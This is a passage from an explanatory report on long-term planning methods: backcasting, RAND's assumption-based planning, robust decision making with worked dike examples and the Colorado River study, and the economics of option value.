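4. Work out how much energy that economy needs. If insulation, better engines and other improvements doubled efficiency by shortly after 2000, the country would use about 95 quads in 2000 and gradually less after that. Most official forecasts for 2000 were between 130 and 170 quads.
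5. Find sources to match each need. Sunlight could heat buildings. Fuel made from farm and forest waste could run all transport if vehicles became three times as efficient, though this would take an industry 10 to 14 times the size, by volume, of American brewing and winemaking. Coal would fill the remaining gap for a time.
6. Work out what has to happen, and when. Lovins thought that a country would need 30 to 40 years to convert its towns to district heating, in which hot water from a shared source warms many buildings. To finish by 2025, it would have to start between 1985 and 1995. Governments would need to begin earlier on energy prices and on more than 3,000 building codes, many of them obsolete.

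If the last step shows that the goal is out of reach, the planner changes the goal or looks for another route. Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, stresses that Robinson wanted to compare how feasible several futures were and what each would involve, not to produce blueprints. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, recommended the method for changes over 20 to 100 years and also suggested working back from a future that people want to avoid.

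Lovins's article attracted so much criticism that a book, *Soft vs hard energy paths*, collected ten replies to it. His projections have a mixed record. CCNR, an anti-nuclear campaign group, considers them much more accurate than his critics' in *The Hard and Soft Energy Paths*. This is fair for total demand, which grew far less than officials had expected. But fossil fuels still supply most American energy, and Lovins's own institute called its 2026 anniversary essay *The Road Not Yet Taken*. Penn State's *'Soft' and 'Hard' Energy Paths* also notes that the projections missed the shale gas boom.

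A wrong date does not refute a backcast, because a backcast is not a prediction. But the result shows that a country will not necessarily take a feasible route to an attractive future.

### When backcasting works better than forecasting

The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg set out in 1996 the conditions that favour backcasting, which Quist summarises. There are five:

- The problem is complex and persistent.
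- Solving it requires major change, because small adjustments will not be enough.
- Dominant trends are part of the problem.
- Markets do not deal with it well, because much of the harm falls on people outside the transaction.
- The time horizon is long enough to develop very different alternatives.

The American energy problem in 1976 met all five conditions. Lovins was already warning that heavy use of coal might change the climate irreversibly, that the price of coal did not include this damage, and that replacing the energy system could take half a century. An electricity company estimating next winter's demand should use a forecast, because its problem meets none of the conditions.

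Dreborg's third condition explains what is wrong with forecasting in such cases. Forecasters extend existing trends, so they rarely find solutions that require breaking one. Their forecasts can also help a trend continue. If a government forecasts that electricity demand will double and builds enough power stations to supply it, the stations' owners have a strong incentive to sell the extra power.

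Two other Swedish researchers, Höjer and Mattsson, proposed in 2000 that planners use both forecasting and backcasting. Planners would first forecast where present trends lead and compare the result with their goal. They would need a backcast only if the trends fell short of the goal. This check takes little effort and keeps planners from designing an unnecessary transformation.

### Bad trends, drift and disagreement

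Lovins's criticism of energy policy applies equally to muddling through. He described officials as moving forward "one power station at a time" and called this "incremental ad-hocracy". Each new station might be sensible given the ones already there, but together they would absorb the money and skills that the soft path needed, until that path was no longer available. An administrator who compares only small changes to present policy will not notice this, because no single step rules out the alternative. Backcasting can reveal the problem by showing what has to start early.

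Backcasting is difficult because people have to agree on the goal. The official projections that Lovins criticised included 450 to 800 nuclear reactors by 2000, whereas he wanted the country to phase out nuclear power. Working back from these two goals would lead to opposite decisions about the next power station. More analysis could show what each choice would cost, but it could not make the two sides agree on a goal. *AI 2040*, a plan for AI that also works back from a chosen future, depends on people agreeing on that future.

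Agreement is easier once a government has adopted a target. In *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios*, Mander, Bows and colleagues (2008) started from the British government's goal of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 60% from 1990 levels by 2050. They then worked out several routes to it with people from outside the research team. Participants could disagree about nuclear power or air travel and still take part, because the exercise did not tie the target to one energy system.

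In the Netherlands, researchers have involved companies, campaigners and officials in backcasting since the early 1990s, partly so that these people will support the result. Quist found that the effects of such exercises varied greatly five or ten years later. The Cynefin Company, a consultancy, objects to the cost of seeking consensus and to directing a complex system toward a goal at all.

Emergent strategy does not require agreement, but it can lead to drift, in which people who each respond sensibly to their own situation produce a pattern that none of them would have chosen. Honda's dependence on an ageing Super Cub in 1966 is a small example, which the company could reverse by designing new motorcycles. Drift is much more dangerous when the steps are hard to undo, such as building power stations that run for 40 years. The case for backcasting is therefore strongest when a trend leads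 somewhere bad and each step makes it harder to change course. Letting strategy emerge makes the most sense when mistakes do little lasting harm and people want different things.

### Combining a destination with a changeable route

Several later methods are designed to keep the long view of backcasting while specifying less of the future. The Natural Step, a sustainability organisation, works back from principles instead of a detailed picture. It compares this to chess, in which players know the rules of checkmate but not where the pieces will stand at the end. The approach comes close to an umbrella strategy, since the principles exclude some outcomes and leave the rest open. Companies such as Ikea have used it.

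*Integrated Backcasting*, by Wilson, Tansey and Leroy, addresses disagreement by combining backcasting with value-focused thinking, in which participants spell out what they care about before they discuss options. This can show whether two groups share more aims than they realised. If they don't, the planners still have to choose between goals.

To handle uncertainty about the outside world, Kok and colleagues (2011) combined backcasting with exploratory scenarios, which describe futures that might arrive whether or not anyone wants them. Suppose a river authority wants clean water and healthy fisheries by 2050. It describes one future with a dry climate and a growing population, and another with a wet climate and a shrinking economy, then works back from the same goal in each. The authority can start restoring wetlands now if that step appears early in both backcasts, and it can delay building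 a new reservoir if that appears only in the dry future.

The authority still needs to know how long it can wait. Adaptive pathways, a method from Dutch water planning, can help it work this out by marking the point at which each action stops being sufficient and another is needed. With both methods, the authority keeps its goal and prepares to change how it gets there. It remains exposed if the goal itself depends on a false assumption, such as that the river will still carry enough water for fish in 2050. To guard against that, planners have to identify the assumptions behind the goal and decide which of them, if false, would require a new goal.

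## Assumption-based planning at RAND (1987 to 2002)

Assumption-based planning is a method for finding the beliefs about the future that a plan depends on, working out which could prove false, and preparing for that. James Dewar and Morlie Levin began developing it in 1987 at RAND, the American research organisation, to solve a planning problem for the US Army, as Dewar recounts in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002).

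### Why the Army needed a new method

Army 21 was an effort by the U.S. Army's Training and Doctrine Command to work out how the Army should fight up to 30 years ahead. Its planners extended current trends into a likely future and planned for that. A year before the Berlin Wall fell, *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept* (Ben-Horin and Schwarz, 1988) criticised the result and recommended comparing several contrasting visions of the future when planning 30 to 40 years ahead.

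During the Cold War, Army planners could be fairly sure that the Soviet Union would remain the main threat for another 10 to 20 years, so they were mostly uncertain about means. After it ended, they were also uncertain about ends, including what the Army would be for. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) recommended the method for uncertainty about ends. They accepted that extending trends works well when the most likely future has at least an even chance of occurring, but in the early 1990s no single future looked that likely.

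Military planners also habitually combined every known threat into one worst-case future and prepared for that. Dewar and colleagues objected that when one threat fades, planners cannot tell which preparations to drop. In assumption-based planning, planners link each action to a specific assumption, so they know what to change when that assumption becomes safer or weaker.

### The five steps

The planner who wants all her city's water to come from the sea by 2060 could test her plan like this.

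1. List the assumptions. An assumption is any judgement about the future on which the plan depends, however certain it seems. Hers include affordable electricity, a sea clean enough to use and a local company that can build the plants.
2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force the plan to change, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail before the end of the planning period. Affordable electricity is both. The local builder might go bankrupt, but the city could hire another, so that assumption is not load-bearing.
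3. Choose signposts. She might watch the price of long-term electricity contracts. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake.
4. Design shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold. The city could sign a 20-year contract with a wind farm. Planners who would welcome an assumption's failure can instead try to bring it about.
5. Design hedging actions, which limit the damage if the assumption fails anyway. The city could keep its old reservoir in repair instead of selling the land.

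Dewar illustrates the difference between the last two steps with a dinner date and an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

The Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent heavily on preparing to do so. Dewar and colleagues still did not count this assumption as load-bearing, because the Army's concept would work even if it had to fight alone.

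Planners look for vulnerable assumptions by asking what could happen, which is a broader question than what will happen. For decades the Army's plans assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an enemy overran Europe, European governments asked the Americans to leave, American voters demanded a withdrawal, or the threat disappeared. The threat did disappear, although planners would not have considered that the most plausible of the four possibilities.

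### Finding assumptions that nobody wrote down

In 1995 Major General John Ellerson, the Army's director of strategy, plans and policy, asked RAND to test Force XXI, a concept for how the Army would operate in the early twenty-first century. *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, by Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, drew mainly on one Army pamphlet. The pamphlet described the future world in its early chapters and what the Army would do in its later ones, so readers could not easily tell which belief about the future each action responded to.

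The team searched the pamphlet for the word "will", which appeared more than 470 times, and for a few others such as "must". They sorted what they found into statements about the world and statements about the Army, then tried to link each belief to an action with "therefore", a word that appeared only five times in the pamphlet.

Some beliefs led to no action. According to the pamphlet, operations other than war, such as peacekeeping, would need large numbers of soldiers, but the Army had not decided what to do about it.

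Actions without a stated reason were more useful to the team, because they usually rested on an unwritten assumption. For example, the pamphlet called for better ways to prevent friendly fire. From this the team inferred the assumptions that soldiers would find it harder to tell friend from enemy on thinly occupied battlefields and that the public would tolerate fewer casualties among its own troops. The team checked its inferences with the pamphlet's main author and the office that maintained it.

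The team's final list had 51 explicit and 21 implicit assumptions. The Army sent them to 36 of its planning units, and 30 replied. Many reviewers rejected the implicit assumption that the Army could always force an enemy to fight and the explicit assumption that Asia would need the most attention. The pamphlet's writers said they had included the Asia assumption because one person suggested it in a comment on the draft.

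Dewar's book describes a simpler technique, in which planners show an outsider their list and say it contains every load-bearing assumption they could think of. The outsider may then name one that had seemed too obvious to mention. Dewar also warns that a plan can create new assumptions. For example, a company that rebuilds its factory to match a competitor may come to depend on interest rates staying stable for three years, when stable rates did not matter to it before.

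### One assumption through all five steps

RAND's first full case was Army 21, which Dewar and Levin described in *Assumption-based planning for Army 21* (1992). They started from a September 1990 draft concept for future Army operations.

For the first step, the team read the documents and interviewed the officers who had developed the concept. Together they agreed on 23 assumptions, 8 of them implicit. One of the 23 was that the Army would continue to play a primary role in keeping the world stable.

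For the second step, the team used the Delphi method, which RAND had invented to collect experts' opinions without one dominant person swaying the rest. They asked 16 specialists, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking after 30 years' sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war, and to guess the Army's new missions. Before guessing, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions. They saw one another's questions, revised their own and ranked them.

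The questions showed which changes the specialists thought possible. One question was whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman, and another was whether the United Nations had become strong enough to enforce sanctions militarily. Either change could end the Army's global role, and without that role the Army would need a different concept. The team therefore treated the assumption as vulnerable and load-bearing, and took it forward with three others.

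The remaining steps took place at a three-day workshop, where participants imagined a world in which the assumption had failed. In this world, the United Nations still called on the American navy and air force for peacekeeping but used regional armies on land, and the US Army had only a minor role overseas.

Participants struggled to find clear signposts for this world. The United Nations had recently sent troops to Croatia, for example, but it could intervene in several conflicts without permanently replacing the United States. No single event would settle the question, so someone would have to weigh the evidence as it built up. Signposts were easier to find for another assumption, that American long-range weapons would remain effective. Other countries would probably demonstrate a countermeasure some time before their forces could use it, which would give the Army a rough idea of how long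 it had.

The participants preferred the world they had imagined to the present one, so they intended their shaping actions to bring it about. They found these actions hard to design because the Army controlled little of what would determine whether that world came about. They wanted the assumption about long-range weapons to hold, and the main shaping action was to fund research into keeping the weapons effective.

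To find hedging actions, the participants redesigned the Army for the imagined world. This Army would have three to five divisions for fighting abroad, a large reserve for domestic help and training, and a group of full-time soldiers to train the reserves. Officers would rotate among the three. They then chose steps towards this design for the Army to take immediately, in case the assumption failed. Dewar and colleagues do not list these steps, but rotating officers early would be a reasonable example, because officers take years to gain experience of all three parts.

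### When to act

Organisations can rarely take every shaping and hedging action at once. To decide which can wait, Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning the signposts would give, and how long the action would take to have an effect. If the warning is longer than the action's lead time, planners can wait for the signpost. They have to start now if the warning would be too short, or if there would be no warning and they could not act quickly enough after the failure.

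If an assumption could fail in 20 years and the hedge against it takes 20 years to complete, planners must start the hedge today. They can wait 17 years if the assumption is safe for 25 years and the hedge takes eight.

A hedge can also interfere with a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where standing still and looking fierce is the best way to prevent an attack. Backing away gives you a head start if the animal attacks, but it may provoke the attack. In such cases they suggest hedging in secret, or waiting to hedge until the shaping action is clearly failing.

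### Testing an end-state plan

Assumption-based planning (ABP) needs an existing plan, and Dewar writes in the chapter "Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool" of his book that it is not useful for planning from scratch. He leaves out the future in which every assumption holds because he thinks considering it would distract planners from what might go wrong.

The method can therefore improve an end-state plan without replacing it. The city planner can keep her goal of taking all the city's water from the sea and learn what would force her to give it up. In AI strategy, analysts have examined the assumptions behind American policy proposals, and *AI 2040* comes with a list of its own assumptions.

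For the method to be useful, the plan has to involve hard choices. RAND learned little when it applied the method to an early version of the Army's plan for modernising its equipment. That version ranked everything the Army might want regardless of cost, so it covered almost any future and did not depend on a particular one. Once the Army had cut the list to fit a budget, the plan relied on a narrower view of the future, which planners could test.

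A good goal can also make some uncertainties irrelevant. In the Force XXI study, Dewar and colleagues give the example of the diplomat George Kennan's policy of containment, which meant that strategists no longer had to work out how to carry a war into the Soviet Union. They considered such visions powerful but hard to develop. For planners without a good vision, they recommended using several scenarios, as their own method does.

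### Whether it improved decisions

The method's developers accepted that they could not prove it worked, so they judged it by whether planners found it useful. By 2002, all four American armed services, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company had applied it. This shows that planners wanted the method, but not that it improved their decisions.

Dewar reports one case in which the method changed a plan. His team found that the Army's proposed doctrine depended on the United States keeping its lead in long-range weapons, and the Army revised the doctrine to address this dependence explicitly. He dates the finding to 1987, although the 1993 report attributes it to the 1990 draft. The United States kept its lead, so the revised doctrine was never tested against losing it.

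In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to depend on the economic boom continuing. The head of planning was taken aback and agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before that work was finished, and Dewar says only that the company was "not entirely surprised".

The Force XXI results are mixed. The team judged the concept weakest in its treatment of operations other than war, which the Army already knew was a problem. The method was more useful for exposing disagreement over assumptions that the concept's developers had taken for granted. All these accounts come from the method's developers, who did not compare its users with similar organisations that planned in other ways.

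### What the method misses

Assumption-based planning does not rank plans, so it gives no rule for choosing between two plans that each depend on five doubtful assumptions. *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, by Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues, explored whether the method could still improve a debate in which strong emotions and deep uncertainty make the options hard to assess. Listing each strategy's assumptions shows what its supporters have to believe, but people still have to decide which beliefs to accept.

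Planners can also find only the failures they can imagine and take seriously. Dewar and colleagues cite the Swiss watchmakers, who produced the first digital watch but dismissed it as a curiosity with little bearing on their business.

The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, complained that planning for uncertainty, which it traced to RAND in the late 1980s, let defence officials treat any remotely possible danger as worth attention. Dewar and colleagues suggest that planners with too many vulnerable assumptions should drop the least risky, measuring risk as an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing. But people facing deep uncertainty may not be able to agree on those probabilities.

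A signpost is useful only if someone monitors it and has a duty to act on it. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to name a suitable organisation to monitor each signpost, such as an intelligence agency for foreign weapons, but none of the five steps gives anyone the authority to respond. If the city records rising electricity prices but no official can halt the next desalination plant, the signpost will not change the plan.

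Finally, the method treats failures one at a time. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 different combinations (2¹⁰ − 1), and Dewar and colleagues thought that examining them all would paralyse planning, so they made an exception only for combinations with clearly special effects. Ian Alexander, in Scenario Plus' *Book Review* of Dewar's book, objects that this is inadequate for complex safety-critical systems, because engineers have already dealt with the simple ways such systems can fail and a serious accident now needs five or more causes at once. Combinations could matter even for the city. It might cope with expensive electricity by drawing on its old reservoir, and with a drought by running its desalination plants harder, but neither response would work well if both happened in the same year.

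## Robust decision making: testing plans against thousands of futures (from 1993)

In robust decision making, analysts compare plans by simulating each one in hundreds or thousands of futures, then find the conditions in which it fails and improve it. Computers also let them examine the combinations of failed assumptions that assumption-based planning mostly leaves out. Lempert and colleagues published the first full application to long-term policy in 2003 and name Dewar's work as one of their inspirations. They also built on an argument about what computer models can do that one of them, Steven Bankes, had made at RAND a decade earlier.

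### From predicting wars to exploring them

Bankes (1992) describes an imaginary combat simulation in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff want to compare weapons before buying them, so they gather the best military experts and programmers, who include every detail that might decide a battle. The program grows to several million lines and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, and its operators can run only a few cases. Critics notice unrealistic results and sometimes find that a small change to an input swings the outcome. The project eventually collapses, and work on its successor begins immediately.

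Very large programs successfully simulate nuclear explosions and the flow of air in wind tunnels, so size alone does not explain such failures. Engineers can check those programs against experiments, but nobody can test a combat model of World War III that way. Bankes argued that extra detail makes an untestable model look realistic without making it more accurate.

He proposed that analysts run such models with many sets of assumptions, and compare several rival models, to look for conclusions that hold in every case. A single run of an untested model shows what follows from one set of assumptions, but it is not a prediction. Suppose a general must choose between two radars. If the cheaper one detects more aircraft even when every doubtful assumption favours the expensive one, the general can buy it without knowing which assumptions are true. Bankes wanted analysts to present an argument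 like this, which others can check, instead of the output of a program.

Bankes set out this approach, called exploratory modelling, in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (*Operations Research*, 1993). The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, trace RAND's work on it to a strategy simulation of the early 1980s, but computers then were not powerful enough to run so many cases.

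### Framing the problem and running the cases

In robust decision making, analysts start by asking the people involved for four kinds of information, known by the letters XLRM. A coastal town that needs a new dike could supply the following:

- Uncertainties (X) are things the town cannot control, such as how fast the sea will rise, how often storms will strike and what construction will cost.
- Levers (L) are the actions open to the town, such as a low dike, a high dike, or a low one with foundations wide enough to carry a higher one later.
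- Relationships (R) connect actions and uncertainties to results. They usually take the form of a computer model, which here would calculate flooding from sea level, storms and the height of the dike.
- Measures (M) are the standards for judging results, such as flood damage, cost and the number of homes demolished to make room. People who want different things can each have their own measure.

The analysts then choose a range for each uncertainty and draw many combinations from those ranges. They often use a Latin hypercube sample, which divides each range into equal slices and draws once from each slice, so that a few hundred futures cover every range in full. In a 2016 study of climate policy, Edmundo Molina-Perez combined 300 such draws for seven uncertainties about technology with 12 versions of how the climate might respond, which gave 3,600 futures.

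Finally, the computer runs every plan in every future and stores the results. The analysts do not need to agree first on how likely each future is.

### Comparing three dikes

To compare plans across futures, analysts often use regret. In symbols, the regret of plan *p* in future *f* is

R(p, f) = max V(q, f) − V(p, f)

where V is the value of a plan's result, and the maximum is the best value that any available plan *q* achieves in that future.

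Suppose the town considers only three futures and scores each dike on its costs and the damage it prevents. The table gives the scores, with regrets in brackets.

| Plan | No sea-level rise | Slow rise | Fast rise | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dike | 10 (0) | 5 (3) | −10 (18) | 18 |
| High dike | 4 (6) | 6 (2) | 8 (0) | 6 |
| Extendable dike | 8 (2) | 8 (0) | 5 (3) | 3 |

If the sea rises fast, the high dike scores best, with 8. The low dike scores −10, so its regret is 8 − (−10) = 18. The extendable dike has the smallest maximum regret, although it is the best choice only if the sea rises slowly.

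The town could instead look for a plan that scores at least 5 in every future. Choosing an option because it meets a set standard is called satisficing. Only the extendable dike meets this standard, because the high dike would score below 5 if the sea did not rise and the town had wasted so much money on it.

An adviser who trusts probabilities could recommend a different dike. If the chances of no rise, slow rise and fast rise are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the expected values are:

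- low dike: 0.8 × 10 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × (−10) = 8.25
- high dike: 0.8 × 4 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.05 × 8 = 4.5
- extendable dike: 0.8 × 8 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.05 × 5 = 7.85

The low dike now comes first. Philosophers and economists dispute whether it is rational to choose by regret when the probabilities favour another option. But the low dike's lead is fragile here. If the chance of slow rise stays at 15%, the extendable dike overtakes it once the chance of fast rise exceeds about 7.4%. The town would have to know whether that chance is nearer 5% or 8%, and climate scientists may be unable to say.

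### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

Testing a plan against thousands of futures produces too many results to read from a table. Analysts therefore use scenario discovery, in which an algorithm searches the stored results for a short description of the conditions under which the plan fails. The algorithm is often the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

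PRIM looks for a "box", meaning a set of futures in which certain uncertainties stay within certain limits. It works as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains every future.
2. Try cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the futures, from the top or bottom of each uncertainty's range. Make the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the futures still in the box.
3. Repeat until the box is too small to be useful. The method is "patient" because it cuts so little each time that one poor cut does limited damage.
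4. Pick one box from the resulting series, and drop any limit that makes little difference.

Analysts pick the box by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all the plan's failures that lie inside the box. Density is the share of futures inside the box in which the plan fails.

Suppose the low dike fails in 200 out of 1,000 futures. One box contains the 300 futures in which the sea rises by more than 60 centimetres, and the dike fails in 190 of them. The box's coverage is 95% (190 of the 200 failures), and its density is 63% (190 of the 300 futures inside it). A smaller box also requires storms to become more frequent. It contains 180 futures, and the dike fails in 150 of them, so coverage falls to 75% while density rises to 83%. The town would prefer the larger box if it most wants to avoid missing a danger, and the smaller one if it wants few false alarms.

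The town can discuss either box, and as with Boston's reservoirs, experts then have to judge only whether its conditions might occur. However, PRIM sets the limits for each uncertainty separately, so it describes some patterns poorly. For example, if the dike fails whenever sea-level rise and storm surge add up to more than two metres, no single box will fit the failures well.

### Redesigning the plan

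Once analysts know where a plan fails, they change it and test it again. They can add the hedging and shaping actions of assumption-based planning, or make a fixed plan adaptive by attaching signposts and triggers. They may also add new futures to see whether the revised plan has new weaknesses.

Lempert and colleagues went through this process several times in their 2003 demonstration on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. RAND experts stood in for the opposing sides of the debate, and the team generated the futures with a modified version of Wonderland, a simple world model. The team first tried fixed strategies, ranging from "Stay the Course" to "Crash Effort", and found none of them robust. It then tried a strategy built around an environmental milestone and searched for the future in which that strategy did worst.

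The team eventually arrived at a strategy it called "Safety Valve", in which governments set ten-year environmental milestones and adjust their policies every year to meet them, unless the cost becomes too high. The strategy performed well on four measures of success across a wide range of futures. The team then asked the experts to imagine surprises that would break with current trends, added these surprises to the model and tested the strategy again.

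Safety Valve still did badly in a few futures. The team said that governments adopting the strategy without a further hedge would be betting that those futures would not occur. It did not recommend the strategy as real policy, because the model lacked detail and the real parties had not taken part.

### The Colorado River study

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet a year equally between two groups of American states, four upstream and three downstream, and a 1944 treaty promises Mexico another 1.5 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) describes the river's future as deeply uncertain because projections of flow and demand vary widely, the current drought has been unexpectedly long and severe, and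 water users have conflicting priorities.

In 2010 the seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the main dams, began to study whether the Colorado River could meet its obligations over the next 50 years. After RAND tested robust decision making on the problem, the bureau adopted the method for the study, published in 2012. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2013) gives RAND's account.

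The analysts created 23,508 futures by combining 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate. They took the flows from historical records, reconstructions of earlier climates and climate models. For each future, the bureau's existing planning model simulated the river and 12 reservoirs month by month until 2060. Two of the main tests were whether the upstream states would let an average of 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow downstream over every ten-year period, and whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, would stay at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

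Scenario discovery showed that Lake Mead was vulnerable when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. Both conditions had occurred in the historical record. In the climate projections, they appeared when the region became at least 2°F (about 1.1°C) warmer and precipitation was below 105% of its historical average, so slightly more rain and snow than in the past might not be enough in a warmer basin. The upstream test failed in futures with a declining supply, which appeared only in the climate projections.

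The study then tested four portfolios of measures such as conservation, reuse of waste water and desalination. One favoured reliable supply and another favoured the environment. A third combined the two, and the fourth contained only the measures they shared. Each simulated year, the model checked the levels of the two largest reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, and the previous five years of river flow. When these fell below set thresholds, it added the next measure from a list ranked by cost-effectiveness.

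In futures with a declining supply, the reliability portfolio and the portfolio that included everything kept Lake Mead out of danger most often, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio did less well but cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion.

Evan Bloom, one of the RAND researchers, extended the analysis in 2015. He measured regret as the extra water a plan would have needed each year to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Keeping the existing rules produced high regret in dry futures, and taking every measure at once produced high regret in wet ones. Plans with triggers were more balanced, although they still invested too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Bloom found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply reached about 30%, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the region would need bigger changes,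 such as new ways of pricing and trading water.

### From the 2012 study to the rules of 2026

After the study, the states and the bureau went ahead with the least-regret measures. They did not adopt a full plan with triggers for the whole river, and the reservoirs kept falling. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) concludes that the 2007 operating rules, which expire this year, were not robust enough, even with almost constant emergency measures in recent years.

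The bureau used methods from the same family to compare replacements. It assessed the range of flows in which each option met its goals, and the flows in which the option was likely to fail, as the Bureau of Reclamation's *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes. It did not rely on probabilities of future flows because, as it explained in the January 2026 draft, there is no scientific consensus on them. For the final version, analysts ran each option through 400 sequences of river flow, according to a conference abstract from RiverWare (2026), whose software they used. The bureau also opened a website where anyone could design and test operating rules.

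None of this had led the seven states to agree on a plan by July 2026, after four years of talks. The bureau therefore proposed a ten-year framework that sets thresholds and permitted ranges. Within these, it can write shorter-term rules and include any agreement the states reach later. The Interior Department (2026) adopted the framework on 21 August, together with operating rules for 2027 and 2028.

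The states could use the analysis to see what each option would do to the reservoirs, but it could not settle who should give up water. It also found no option that was safe in every future. The Bureau of Reclamation warns that in critically dry conditions, even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs.

### Evidence on whether people decide better

As with assumption-based planning, there is more evidence that planners use robust decision making than that it improves their decisions. The Water Utility Climate Alliance, a group of ten large American utilities, recommends methods for deep uncertainty as best practice. Conservation groups welcomed the bureau's draft because it no longer assumed that the river would soon recover (Audubon, 2026), but they had long-standing views about the river, so their approval is weak evidence about the method.

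Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues tested part of the approach in a controlled experiment, published in 2017 as *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked participants to explore strategies for managing a fishery with a computer tool and recommend one. Some saw results for separate scenarios, and others saw probabilistic forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that performed well across the full range of uncertainty, and seemed to pay more attention to the worst cases.

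This experiment shows that the way analysts present uncertainty changes what people choose, but not that the people who saw scenarios chose better. Someone with good reason to believe a forecast may be right to accept a small chance of a bad result, as the adviser who recommends the low dike does. The participants also did not go through the full process of finding a plan's weaknesses and redesigning it.

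The Colorado River offers some evidence of how the method works in practice. The 2012 study identified conditions that would endanger Lake Mead, and the reservoir later fell to historic lows, so the warning was useful. But the states had that warning for more than 13 years without agreeing on a lasting solution, and nobody can say whether they would have done worse without it.

### Dependence on the model

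Analysts need a simulation model that represents the problem well enough and runs fast enough to repeat thousands of times. The Bureau of Reclamation already had one for the Colorado, but for many problems analysts have to build one. Bankes warned that they tend to model in detail what they know how to model and ignore the rest. If the town's flood model leaves out water seeping under the dike, running it in 10,000 futures instead of 100 will not reveal that danger.

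Technical choices can matter as much as the uncertainties that analysts explore. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews models that combine the economy and the climate. In one widely used model, calculating in steps of ten years instead of one raised the recommended carbon tax by up to about 50%. An analyst who varied economic growth and the climate's sensitivity but kept the ten-year steps would carry this distortion into every run. Using several different models, as Bankes advises, is a partial safeguard, though it takes more work.

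Language models may reduce that work. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to turn written descriptions of two problems, pollution in a lake and bidding in an electricity market, into working simulations. They got acceptable results for both after people had checked and corrected the output a few times. But the lake problem is a standard exercise with published code, which may have been in ChatGPT's training data. Even with a faster first draft, analysts would still have to work out whether the simulation resembles the real system, which would be particularly difficult if they were applying robust decision making to advanced AI.

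### Who chooses the range of futures

The method avoids probabilities at the start, but its results still depend on which futures the analysts choose to include. Western Resource Advocates, an environmental group, reports that under the bureau's "no action" option, downstream users would face cuts related to "deadpool" in 70% of 1,200 modelled futures. Deadpool is the level below which water can no longer flow out through a dam. The 70% is a share of the futures included, not the probability of cuts. Including more wet futures would have lowered it.

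Adding a future can also change the rankings. Suppose the town adds a fourth future in which the sea rises very fast, and the low, high and extendable dikes score −20, 6 and −2. The maximum regrets become 26, 6 and 8, so the high dike now does best. The extendable dike no longer meets the minimum score of 5 in every future, and no other option does either.

Lempert's team asked its experts to invent surprises partly to guard against too narrow a range of futures. In the town's case, an engineer who dismisses very fast sea-level rise as far-fetched settles the choice between the high dike and the extendable one before the computer runs any cases. But including every conceivable disaster also causes problems, because the most extreme future can then determine the choice.

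## Adaptive pathways: planning when to change the plan (1974 to today)

A town that builds an extendable dike still has to decide when to extend it. If it acts too early, it may pay for height it never needs, and if it acts too late, the sea will come over the top. With adaptive pathways, planners work out in advance how long each action will be sufficient, which actions could follow it, and how early work on the next one must start. Dutch researchers developed the method for water planning in the early 2010s, but economists had shown much earlier why keeping a choice open can be valuable.

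### The value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about developing natural land. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the problem with two periods. A landowner who preserves a site now can choose again later, when she knows more about the benefits, but she can't if she develops it now.

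Suppose a town is considering a marina on a salt marsh that nobody could restore afterwards. The marina will gain the town £100 million if enough boats come and lose it £60 million if they don't, with equal chances. Leaving the marsh alone gains nothing. Waiting a year makes either result £10 million worse, but by then the town will know about the boats. In millions of pounds:

- Building now is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−60) = 20.
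- Waiting, and then building only if the news is good, is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0 = 45.
- Building a year late without having learned anything is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × (−70) = 10.

If the town compares building now with never building, it will build. It does better to wait, because it can then avoid the loss.

Learning is worth 45 − 10 = 35 to a town that has already decided to wait. Economists call this the quasi-option value. In symbols it is

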